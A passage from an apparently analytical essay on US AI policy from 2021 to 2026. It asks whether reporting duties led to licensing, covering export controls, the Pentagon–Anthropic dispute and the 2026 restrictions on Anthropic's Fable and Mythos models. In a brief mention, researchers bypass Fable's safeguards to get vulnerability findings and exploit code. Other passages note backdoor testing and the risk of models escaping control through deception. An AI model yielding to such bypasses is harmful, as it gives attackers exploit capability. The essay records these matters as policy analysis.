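Lawyers raised civil-liberties concerns about surveillance as soon as Trump signed the 2021 order. The law firm Wiley warned clients in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* that the order could expand the government's ability to "monitor and track users" of many internet services. A rule about foreign customers also affects Americans, because a provider has to question all its customers to find out which are foreign.

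The objection is strongest for AI. No publicly known model had passed $10^{26}$ operations when Commerce made its proposal, so the checks would have collected the names, addresses and payment details of many foreign customers, almost none of whom could have been training a model the government wanted reported. The identity checks were meant to catch hackers, as a supporter would point out, so the AI reports can't justify collecting most of the data.

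Industry's obvious complaint about the checks is their cost, which is hardest on small providers, as Commerce's question about them suggests. Customers who disliked the checks could also move to a cloud company with no American connection. American firms would then lose business, and the government would know less than before.

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025, and none seems to have appeared since. The proposed rule came nearest to the cloud route, in which providers check their customers and then turn some away.

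### An export licence for model weights

On 15 January 2025, five days before Trump's inauguration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a much stronger measure, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. It was meant to control where in the world people could train or store the most powerful AI models, so it required licences to export both chips and finished model weights.

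The chip licences applied worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the buyer. Companies based in 18 allies, such as Japan and Germany, could mostly go on buying without a licence if they promised not to pass the chips on. BIS kept its existing strict rules for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Everyone else faced a limit measured in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For a chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, this is

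$$1{,}000 \times 16 = 16{,}000$$

The standard limit for a country was 790 million through 2027, or about 49,000 such chips. Small orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year for each buyer did not count towards this limit, and companies that accepted strict security conditions could get far more. Under one of these arrangements, a company headquartered in the United States could build data centres around the world, but had to keep at least half of its AI computing power at home.

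The weights licence was new. It covered closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer has not published, if training had taken more than $10^{26}$ operations. An American developer with such a model would have faced these rules:

| What the developer does | Did it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Trains the model in the United States, or launches it there | No |
| Sells foreign customers access through a chatbot or programming interface | No new requirement |
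| Publishes the weights on the internet | No |
| Stores the weights in its own data centre in Brazil | No, if it met security conditions |
| Gives the weights to a French company in France | No, if the French company met security conditions |
| Gives the weights to a Brazilian company | Yes, and BIS would presume that the answer was no |
| Sends the weights to a data centre in China | Yes, and BIS would presume that the answer was no |

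BIS said it would presume that licence applications should be refused because a terrorist group that obtained the weights once could keep the model's full abilities permanently, and because weights are so easy to copy that a single leak would be hard to contain. BIS did not restrict smaller models because copies were already stored all over the world.

A private transfer of the weights to the Brazilian company needed a licence, but publishing them for everyone, including that company, did not. BIS defended this by saying that it knew of no published model trained on more than $10^{26}$ operations, and that the benefits of open models to researchers and small businesses outweighed the risks "for now". It promised to keep monitoring those risks, so a later rule on published weights remained possible.

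The exemption for open models also covered any closed model once someone published one as capable, because there was then no reason to steal the closed one. In practice, the threshold could therefore only rise. Developers who started from a published model could add at least $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations of their own training before the rule applied to the result. At Heim and Koessler's price, that is about $14 million of fine-tuning. This should have satisfied Dylan Dean, who had worried about small firms that adapt Meta's models.

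### Where the rule touched training at home

Export law can apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign person there counts as an export. Applied strictly, this rule could have forced American laboratories to get a licence before letting a Chinese or Indian employee work with their best models. BIS exempted the employees of companies with headquarters in the United States or the 18 allies. The exemption would not have covered employees at an Indian company's branch in California.

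BIS also gave American cloud companies a new "red flag", its term for a warning sign that a customer may break export rules. It applied when a provider helped to train a model above the threshold for a company whose parent was outside the favoured countries, even if the customer was an American subsidiary and the chips were in the United States. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to send the weights abroad, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. A provider that ignored the red flag risked aiding a violation.

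This came closer to the cloud route than the 2024 proposal did, because a provider would have had a legal reason to refuse a customer who lacked a licence. But the subsidiary could still train any model without a licence, provided the weights stayed in the country.

### The same number, a different law

The diffusion rule relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce list sensitive items and forbid their export without a licence. Critics of the reporting duty had a reasonable argument that the Defense Production Act did not cover it. A similar argument was much harder to make against the diffusion rule, because the 2018 Act is designed to let Commerce refuse export licences.

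The Act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and take comments before it has legal force. BIS proposed its reporting rule in September 2024 and never finished it. Four months after that proposal, it issued the licensing rule, which took legal effect immediately, though companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. For exports, the legal path to licensing was therefore shorter than the path to reporting, which is hard to square with the idea that reporting is the easy first step and licensing the hard second one.

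BIS expected licensing to produce information. It wrote that one purpose of the worldwide chip licence was to give the government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of advanced chips. Slippery-slope arguments about the 2023 order had predicted that reporting would come first and lead to licensing.

Biden's order did influence the rule. BIS kept the order's figure of $10^{26}$ and quoted its definition of model weights, which is some evidence for the habit route. In line with the agency route, the AI Safety Institute, which had been testing models under voluntary agreements, was to advise on whether a closed model was more capable than the best open one. BIS also drew on two studies that the order had commissioned. A Homeland Security report on weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the licence, and a Commerce report on open weights helped to justify leaving published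 models out of it.

BIS did not mention in its explanation what developers had told it in the January questionnaire. Those answers were confidential, so their absence from a public document is weak evidence that officials ignored them. But BIS could make its case without them, by arguing from what its experts and the intelligence agencies expected of the next generation of models and from the general finding that more compute makes models better.

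Chip export controls could also have led to licences for model weights. BIS had required licences to sell advanced chips to China since October 2022, a year before Biden's order, and it tightened those rules in 2023 and again in 2024. In the diffusion rule, it called its new limits on large clusters "a logical extension" of those controls. BIS was already blocking sales to China of the chips used to train models, so it had an obvious reason to stop the finished models from going there too.

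### Did this fulfil the forecast?

From October 2023, developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. In January 2025, the government announced that they would need a licence to export the weights of such a model to most of the world. Anyone who had predicted only that a licence would one day be required at that threshold would have been right, and sooner than many sceptics would have guessed.

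The diffusion rule imposed a formal licence that the government could refuse. The critics were fully right about that, but largely wrong about the stage at which it would apply. Bailey feared drug-style approval and Thierer feared permission slips for launching products, but under the rule a company could train a model, launch it in America and sell access to it abroad without asking anyone for permission. Because BIS excluded published weights, the rule did not restrict the release of open models either.

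How much the episode should change anyone's mind depends on how likely such a rule was without the reporting duty. Take the reader who began 2024 with a 30% belief that reporting leads to licensing and ended it at 28%. Suppose an export licence for weights had a 40% chance of appearing by early 2025 if reporting really does lead to licensing, and a 30% chance if it does not, since the chip controls were growing anyway. The belief then becomes

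$$\frac{0.28 \times 0.4}{0.28 \times 0.4 + 0.72 \times 0.3} \approx 34\%$$

The 40% and 30% figures are guesses, but they would have to be much further apart for the diffusion rule to be strong evidence. "Partial fulfilment" seems to describe fairly what the rule did but to overstate how far the rule supports the critics' reasoning.

### A rule that never applied

No developer ever had to request the licence. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the diffusion rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster recalls in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that industry and American allies protested over the rule's effects.

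Officials had promised in a press release not to enforce the diffusion rule, but the release did not repeal it, and the licence requirement for model weights stayed on the books for another eighteen months. According to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, in November 2025 to decide whether the announcement was itself legally a "rule". In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that its promise did not cover older requirements, so exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies based in China. BIS formally removed the category for model weights on 19 November 2026.

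The withdrawal counts against any version of the forecast that says licensing would be permanent once introduced, because this licence did not survive its first change of government. But Commerce withdrew only the regulation, and the government used the underlying statute again in June 2026 to place export controls on models from the AI company Anthropic.

### Renting chips that China cannot buy

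The rule that finally removed the diffusion rule also created a new licence to address a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but it could pay a data centre in, say, Malaysia to run its work on them. BIS had itself opened this gap. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the bureau advised in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was outside the export rules, and confirmed that view in 2014.

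By late 2026 the gap had become a scandal. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported on the new rule beside a photograph of the Singapore offices of Megaspeed International, a data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau credited the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for the term "artificial intelligence".)

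*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2026) sets out the new licence requirement, which took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS decides each application on its merits, without the presumption of refusal it had planned for model weights.

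"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. Using the same chip as before, that is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000} = 750\ \text{chips}$$

Meeting the cluster threshold in Biden's order would have taken about 100,000 of these chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. The new rule therefore covers customers far too small to meet the 2023 order's thresholds. BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them.

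Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid needing a licence by splitting a Chinese customer's work between two buildings. An owner who bought chips for some other purpose needs a licence before turning them over to Chinese customers on this scale. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

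BIS also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts American companies building there if the exporter files reports. Reporting here is a lighter alternative to a licence, for firms that BIS trusts.

The rule also brings back customer checks. Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must investigate who their customers are, including any indirect Chinese ownership. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required American providers to collect identities from foreign customers in general, mainly because of hacking. The 2026 checks focus more narrowly on Chinese customers and have harsher consequences, since a supplier that finds a large Chinese customer must get a licence or stop supplying it.

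### Why a chip licence is not a training licence

The November rule is the clearest case so far of the government deciding who may use large amounts of computing for AI. It came from an administration that had scrapped both the reporting duty and the diffusion rule. It is still a different kind of measure from what Microsoft and Altman proposed in 2023.

| | Licence to train at home, as Microsoft proposed it | Remote-access licence of November 2026 |
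|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The AI developer | The chip exporter, or whoever owns or runs the data centre |
| What triggers it | The model's training compute or its abilities | The customer's home country and the amount of computing |
| Does it matter whether the model is dangerous? | Yes, that is the point | No, apart from the exemption for recommendation systems |
| An American company training in America | Needs a licence | Needs none |

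A Chinese company now needs the American government's permission to run even a harmless translation model on 1,000 of these chips in Singapore. The rule doesn't apply to an American company that uses 100,000 of them in Texas to train a model that helps people attack power grids.

Commerce could not require American developers to get a licence for training just by changing an export-control threshold. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a model that an American company trains and keeps in the United States involves none of these. Commerce would need a different law, probably a new one.

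The politics differ too. Volokh's equality mechanism is weak here because the restricted group is Chinese companies, and few American voters are likely to demand that their own firms share the burden. American developers may gain from the rule, since it takes computing away from their rivals. A domestic licence would fall on companies with lobbyists in Washington and employees in many congressional districts, so the ease with which BIS restricted foreign customers is weak evidence about whether Congress would license American companies.

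The export controls can still be read as a slippery slope, but one that began with a licence requirement for chips in 2022, a year before Biden asked any developer for a report. BIS restricted chip sales to China that year, widened the list of countries in 2023, added memory chips in 2024, tried to cover the whole world and model weights in 2025, and extended the controls to rented computing in 2026. It called both the 2025 cluster limits and the 2026 step "a logical extension" of what it was already doing. Each step looked modest beside the one before, which fits Volokh's small-change tolerance well.

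## January 2025 to March 2026: the revocation and what outlived the order

The reporting duty in Biden's order ended on Trump's first day back in office, while his administration dropped some of Biden's export controls on AI and later added others. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump had pledged to get rid of the order "on Day One" and to stop anyone from using AI to censor Americans (The Washington Times, 2024). Republicans repeated the promise in their July 2024 platform, where they called the order "dangerous" (Defense One, 2024) and complained that it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes left-wing ideas (Fortune, 2024).

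Neither Trump nor the platform gave licensing as the reason for repeal. Trump's worry about censorship was closer to that of the twenty attorneys general who had written to Commerce in February 2024. Adam Thierer, who had warned of permission slips in 2023, now objected mainly to how Biden had acted. In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he called the platform's promise an "unsurprising backlash" and said the White House should not have tried to make AI laws by decree.

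### What the revocation ended

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 Biden administration orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists Biden's AI order 59th. The order's opening passage justified the revocations by criticising diversity programmes, immigration policy and climate policy, and did not mention AI.

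Trump later attributed the revocation to an order he signed three days after it. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December 2025 order, he wrote that he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" under Executive Order 14179. But the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) refers to Biden's order as already revoked, and Trump's March 2025 letter to Congress names Executive Order 14148 as the one that revoked it.

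Executive Order 14179 required Trump's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order. It did not name the policies it targeted, as Fortune (2025) noted. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that got in the way of American "global AI dominance", as far as the law allowed, and grant any available exemptions in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

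| What existed in January 2025 | What it rested on | Effect of the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report on large models and clusters | Biden's order, using section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Ended |
| BIS's proposed rule on quarterly reports | Section 705, a 2012 order by President Obama, and Biden's order | BIS no longer had instructions to finish it |
| Companies' answers to the January 2024 questionnaire | Section 705 and BIS's survey rules | Confidentiality rules still applied |
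| Planned identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Trump's order of 2021, which Biden's order extended | Biden's additions ended; Trump's order stood |
| Agreements to test AI companies' models | The companies' consent | None |

BIS's quarterly reporting rule was only a proposal, so there was no rule in force to suspend. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists only one document in the rule's official file, the proposal itself. BIS seems to have abandoned the rule without formally withdrawing it.

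BIS could still have sent AI developers another compulsory questionnaire the week after the revocation, though it was no longer under presidential orders to do so. Two of the three sources of authority it had cited in its Federal Register proposal were still in force: the Defense Production Act and the 2012 order, which divides the Act's powers among agencies. Executive Order 14148 also left intact any power that a statute gives to an agency.

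No public notice explains what BIS did with the answers it already had. The revocation did not lift the confidentiality rules covering them, which came from the Act and BIS's own regulations. It also did not stop officials from using what they had learned, so the reports might still have been useful for a later licensing system.

Trump kept stronger powers over foreign customers than the ones he gave up. His letter to Congress said that the national emergency over foreign hacking, declared in 2015, remained in effect. He could therefore still use the emergency statute, which allows licensing of foreign dealings, and his own 2021 order, with its bans on the accounts of suspected hackers.

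### A test cut short

Trump abolished the reports less than a year after BIS sent out its questionnaire and before any licensing system existed, so reporting had not made licensing inevitable. No developer had needed federal permission for a model, apart from an export licence requirement that never took effect. Neil Chilson and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation were also wrong to fear that the reports would continue indefinitely. Steven Sinofsky had correctly pointed out that one president can easily undo another's orders.

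But few critics had claimed that licensing was inevitable. Their argument required only that reporting make it more likely, and one year is too short to test that. Suppose that in every year the reporting duty lasted, there was a 10% chance that it would turn into licensing. Over ten years, the chance of licensing would be

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

The chance of licensing within one year would be only 10%. Someone who believed this in 2023 had good reason to fear the order, but would still have thought licensing unlikely in the first year.

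Statisticians call an observation like this censored, which means that the event had not happened when they stopped watching but might have happened later. Censoring does little harm if the reason for stopping has nothing to do with the event. It would matter here if Republicans had revoked the order because licensing was getting closer, since critics could then say that the reporting duties had been leading to licensing and that their warnings had prevented it.

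There is little evidence that fear of licensing drove the revocation. The complaint about innovation may have included some of that fear, but Trump and his party talked more about speech and ideology, and the election turned mostly on other issues. Because the revocation was mostly unrelated to the prediction, a reader who put the chance that reporting leads to licensing at 34% after the diffusion rule has little reason to change that estimate. Supporters of the order can't claim vindication either, because nobody knows what officials would have done once dozens of models had crossed the threshold.

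### The testing institute gets a new name

The US AI Safety Institute continued after the order was revoked. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed an agreement giving it access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would also work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the agreements were not legally binding.

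NIST wrote that the government had set up the institute following Biden's order and that the testing would build on the order. But the agreements could continue without the order because the companies had signed them voluntarily, not under a legal duty that Trump could cancel.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". He also promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had always been voluntary.

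CAISI's new duties were much like its old ones. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called this a continuation of the institute's core mission. The examples did not include one danger named in Biden's order, models that escape human control through deception. CAISI also got new work, including studying foreign models for hidden backdoors and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. In July 2025 the administration's action plan gave it the lead in testing advanced models for risks to national security.

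The administration had called the order dangerous but evidently still wanted to know what the models could do, which kept the agency route to licensing open. But BIS, not CAISI, had collected the compulsory reports. If CAISI later gained the power to approve or block models, that would be better evidence that voluntary testing leads to licensing than that compulsory reporting does.

### The threshold in state law and in Congress

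The order's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations remained in use in state law after the order was revoked. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more computing than that and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their safety plans, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The law counts computing used for fine-tuning together with the original training, which settles the question Dylan Dean had raised about Biden's order. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same threshold and, as amended, imposes similar duties. Its original text would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal. Both laws require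 disclosure without requiring developers to get permission.

Some members of Congress did want to require permission. In April 2024 four senators led by Mitt Romney, a Republican, published a framework for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer would notify an oversight body before training such a model and would need a licence before releasing it. To get one, it would have to show adequate safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and the type of licence would determine how widely it could share the model. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware would vet their customers and report large purchases. The framework was much like Microsoft's 2023 blueprint, except that it did not require a licence to train a model.

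Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which was based on the framework, on 19 December 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, and developers of the largest models would have had to satisfy that office before release. The bill lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and Romney retired the same day.

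Senators Hawley and Blumenthal tried again with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced on 29 September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over the material officials requested, which could include the model's weights. Developers that released a model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have about a year to propose permanent federal oversight to Congress. The bill had not left committee by March 2026.

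The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have banned developers from releasing models if they did not cooperate with its tests, but it set no standard that a model had to pass. This is closer to required testing than to a licence, though news coverage described the bill as a federal approval system. In practice the difference might have been small, since officials could have delayed a release for a long time by repeatedly asking for more material.

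Hawley and Blumenthal published their licensing framework the month before Biden signed the order, so they can't have got the idea of licensing from its reporting duty. They may have taken the threshold in their 2025 bill from the order. That threshold had excluded nearly every model on the market in 2023, whereas their 2023 framework would have covered GPT-4. If the order influenced them, it seems to have made their proposal narrower.

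Romney's framework is better evidence for the critics. It appeared six months after the order and required a licence at the same compute threshold, which is how the habit route was supposed to work. But several proposals from 2023 had already combined notice of training runs with a licence, so the senators could have got the idea without the order. Congress did not vote on either bill.

### The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act

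In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the statute behind Biden's reporting duty, against Anthropic. The Department of Defense used the company's Claude models under an agreement that banned their use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department demanded a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but refused to drop these two. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

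Hegseth said at the meeting that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government and military business. Alternatively, he might use the Act to designate the company essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory". Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported the threat to use the Act on the day of the meeting, and Amodei confirmed it two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says the government did not dispute Anthropic's account of the meeting in the lawsuit that followed.

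In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) concluded from the reporting that Hegseth's threat probably relied on Title I of the Act, whereas Biden's order had used the power to gather information in Title VII. Besides giving government orders priority, Title I lets the president require a company to accept a contract. It also lets him allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence needs. Rozenshtein called these broader powers largely untested and described the move from reports to compulsion as "an enormous escalation".

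The strength of the legal case would have depended on what Hegseth demanded. If he wanted Claude without the two contractual restrictions, the government could argue that it was buying an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so this was a new product. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

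Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. It might also have violated the company's freedom of speech, if choices about how to train a model count as expression. Axios, citing a senior official, reported that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt the model itself, "without any safeguards". The department may not have needed this, since the court found that the restrictions existed only in the contract and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically.

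Biden's order did little to make the threat possible. Trump had revoked it 13 months earlier, and its reporting duty gave no legal support for forcing a company to sell something. Rozenshtein thought the 2023 duty did make it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But he also noted that the government regularly used Title I to get priority when buying software and IT services, which is a closer precedent than the reporting duty.

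Republicans had called Biden's much milder use of the Defense Production Act overreach, and now Democrats objected to Hegseth's threat to use it against Anthropic. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to help Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

The threat was also close to the opposite of licensing, since Hegseth wanted to force a company to supply a product. Most critics in 2023 had not predicted anything like this, but the attorneys general came close in 2024 when they warned that officials would use the reports to pressure developers. The Pentagon did not need the reports to pressure Anthropic, because Anthropic was already its supplier under an agreement worth up to $200 million.

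Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Act. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called the designation political theatre in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*. A court had temporarily blocked the designation by late March and ruled it unlawful in August, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge cited the threat to use the Act as evidence, because it implied that the company was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. A Pentagon official insisted afterwards that the designation stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply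 chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

Rozenshtein had argued that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change what companies did. The threat did not change Anthropic's position. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before Hegseth made the threat, though some may have had no objection to those terms.

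## April to December 2026: the government gains a say over model releases

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. It gave a small group of partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. OpenAI had a similar scheme, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. Each company decided who got access. By July, CNBC had reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had started to make that decision instead.

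The administration considered strong measures early on. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, suggested that new models might go through an approval process like the one for drugs, a comparison Ronald Bailey had used as a warning in 2023. The order the White House drafted was much milder but still nearly failed.

### The cancelled signing

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that parts of the industry worried a voluntary review could become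 de facto licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Other technology leaders also called, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

This was the same kind of slippery-slope argument that critics had made about Biden's order, but the feared first step was now voluntary testing, and the argument came from within Trump's own circle. Others in that circle wanted more regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had just urged Trump to make testing compulsory.

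A leaked draft had a 90-day window for review before release. Neil Chilson, who had testified against Biden's order in 2024, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model were reviewed for the full 90 days, testers would be reviewing about six at any time, compared with two under a 30-day window.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order was worth its drawbacks, though they accepted that a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one. They mainly argued that the government would get involved whether or not Trump signed anything. Without an order, it would do so through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case, which the former White House adviser Dean Ball called "opaque and essentially lawless". They also predicted that the White House would improvise and overreach after a serious scare. Trump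 signed a version of the order a week later, but the White House still improvised.

### Executive Order 14409

Most of the order that Trump signed on 2 June concerns defence against hackers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It told agencies to protect their own networks and directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate fixes for software flaws.

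Under Section 3, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which new models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability and a classified threshold. The definition does not depend on training compute. Officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company that takes part can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

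The order gives the government access to a model up to 30 days before the developer releases it "to other trusted partners". News reports usually described this as 30 days before public release, but the partners get their own period of early access first. The order sets no limit on how long that period lasts, so a company that followed the whole sequence could wait well over a month to launch.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The leaked draft had the same clause. The clause is weaker than a ban on licensing, because it only prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licence. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power to require export licences.

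The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, took the order at face value. Its *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review as voluntary and short of formal licensing, and warns that it might miss dangerous models if big developers decline to take part. It also warns that hackers could target the sensitive details about models that the government would hold, much as critics had warned about the reports required by Biden's order.

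### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off both models from every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter.

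The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it asked to write the exploit could do so, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check it.

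Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the letter at a House hearing in July. He denied that a phone call had prompted it and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When pressed on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the federal body that tests models. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are right, Commerce restricted a model whose safeguards the government's own testers considered strong, though they may have tested the old safeguards only after the letter went out.

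Commerce imposed the licence requirement through an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company, privately and without a new regulation, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler said that such letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He confirmed that this one had not gone through interagency review.

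It is doubtful that the law allowed this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that export law reaches foreign nationals inside the United States only if controlled technology is "released" to them. The article adds that BIS has said potential access is not a release and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Fable users type requests and get answers, but they never see the model's weights or source code.

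Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers amount to a copy, selling answers might amount to handing over the technology. The essay counters with a similar case in export law. Engineers can, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules on exports within the United States still exclude finished programs.

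The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, although the letter applied to nationals of every country. The diffusion rule's unenforced licence requirement for model weights would not have helped Commerce, because it did not cover customers who use a model through a chatbot.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. Anthropic, the company with the most at stake, complied and negotiated.

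### The terms of return

Commerce eased its restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos*, the approval also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, nineteen days after Anthropic had switched it off.

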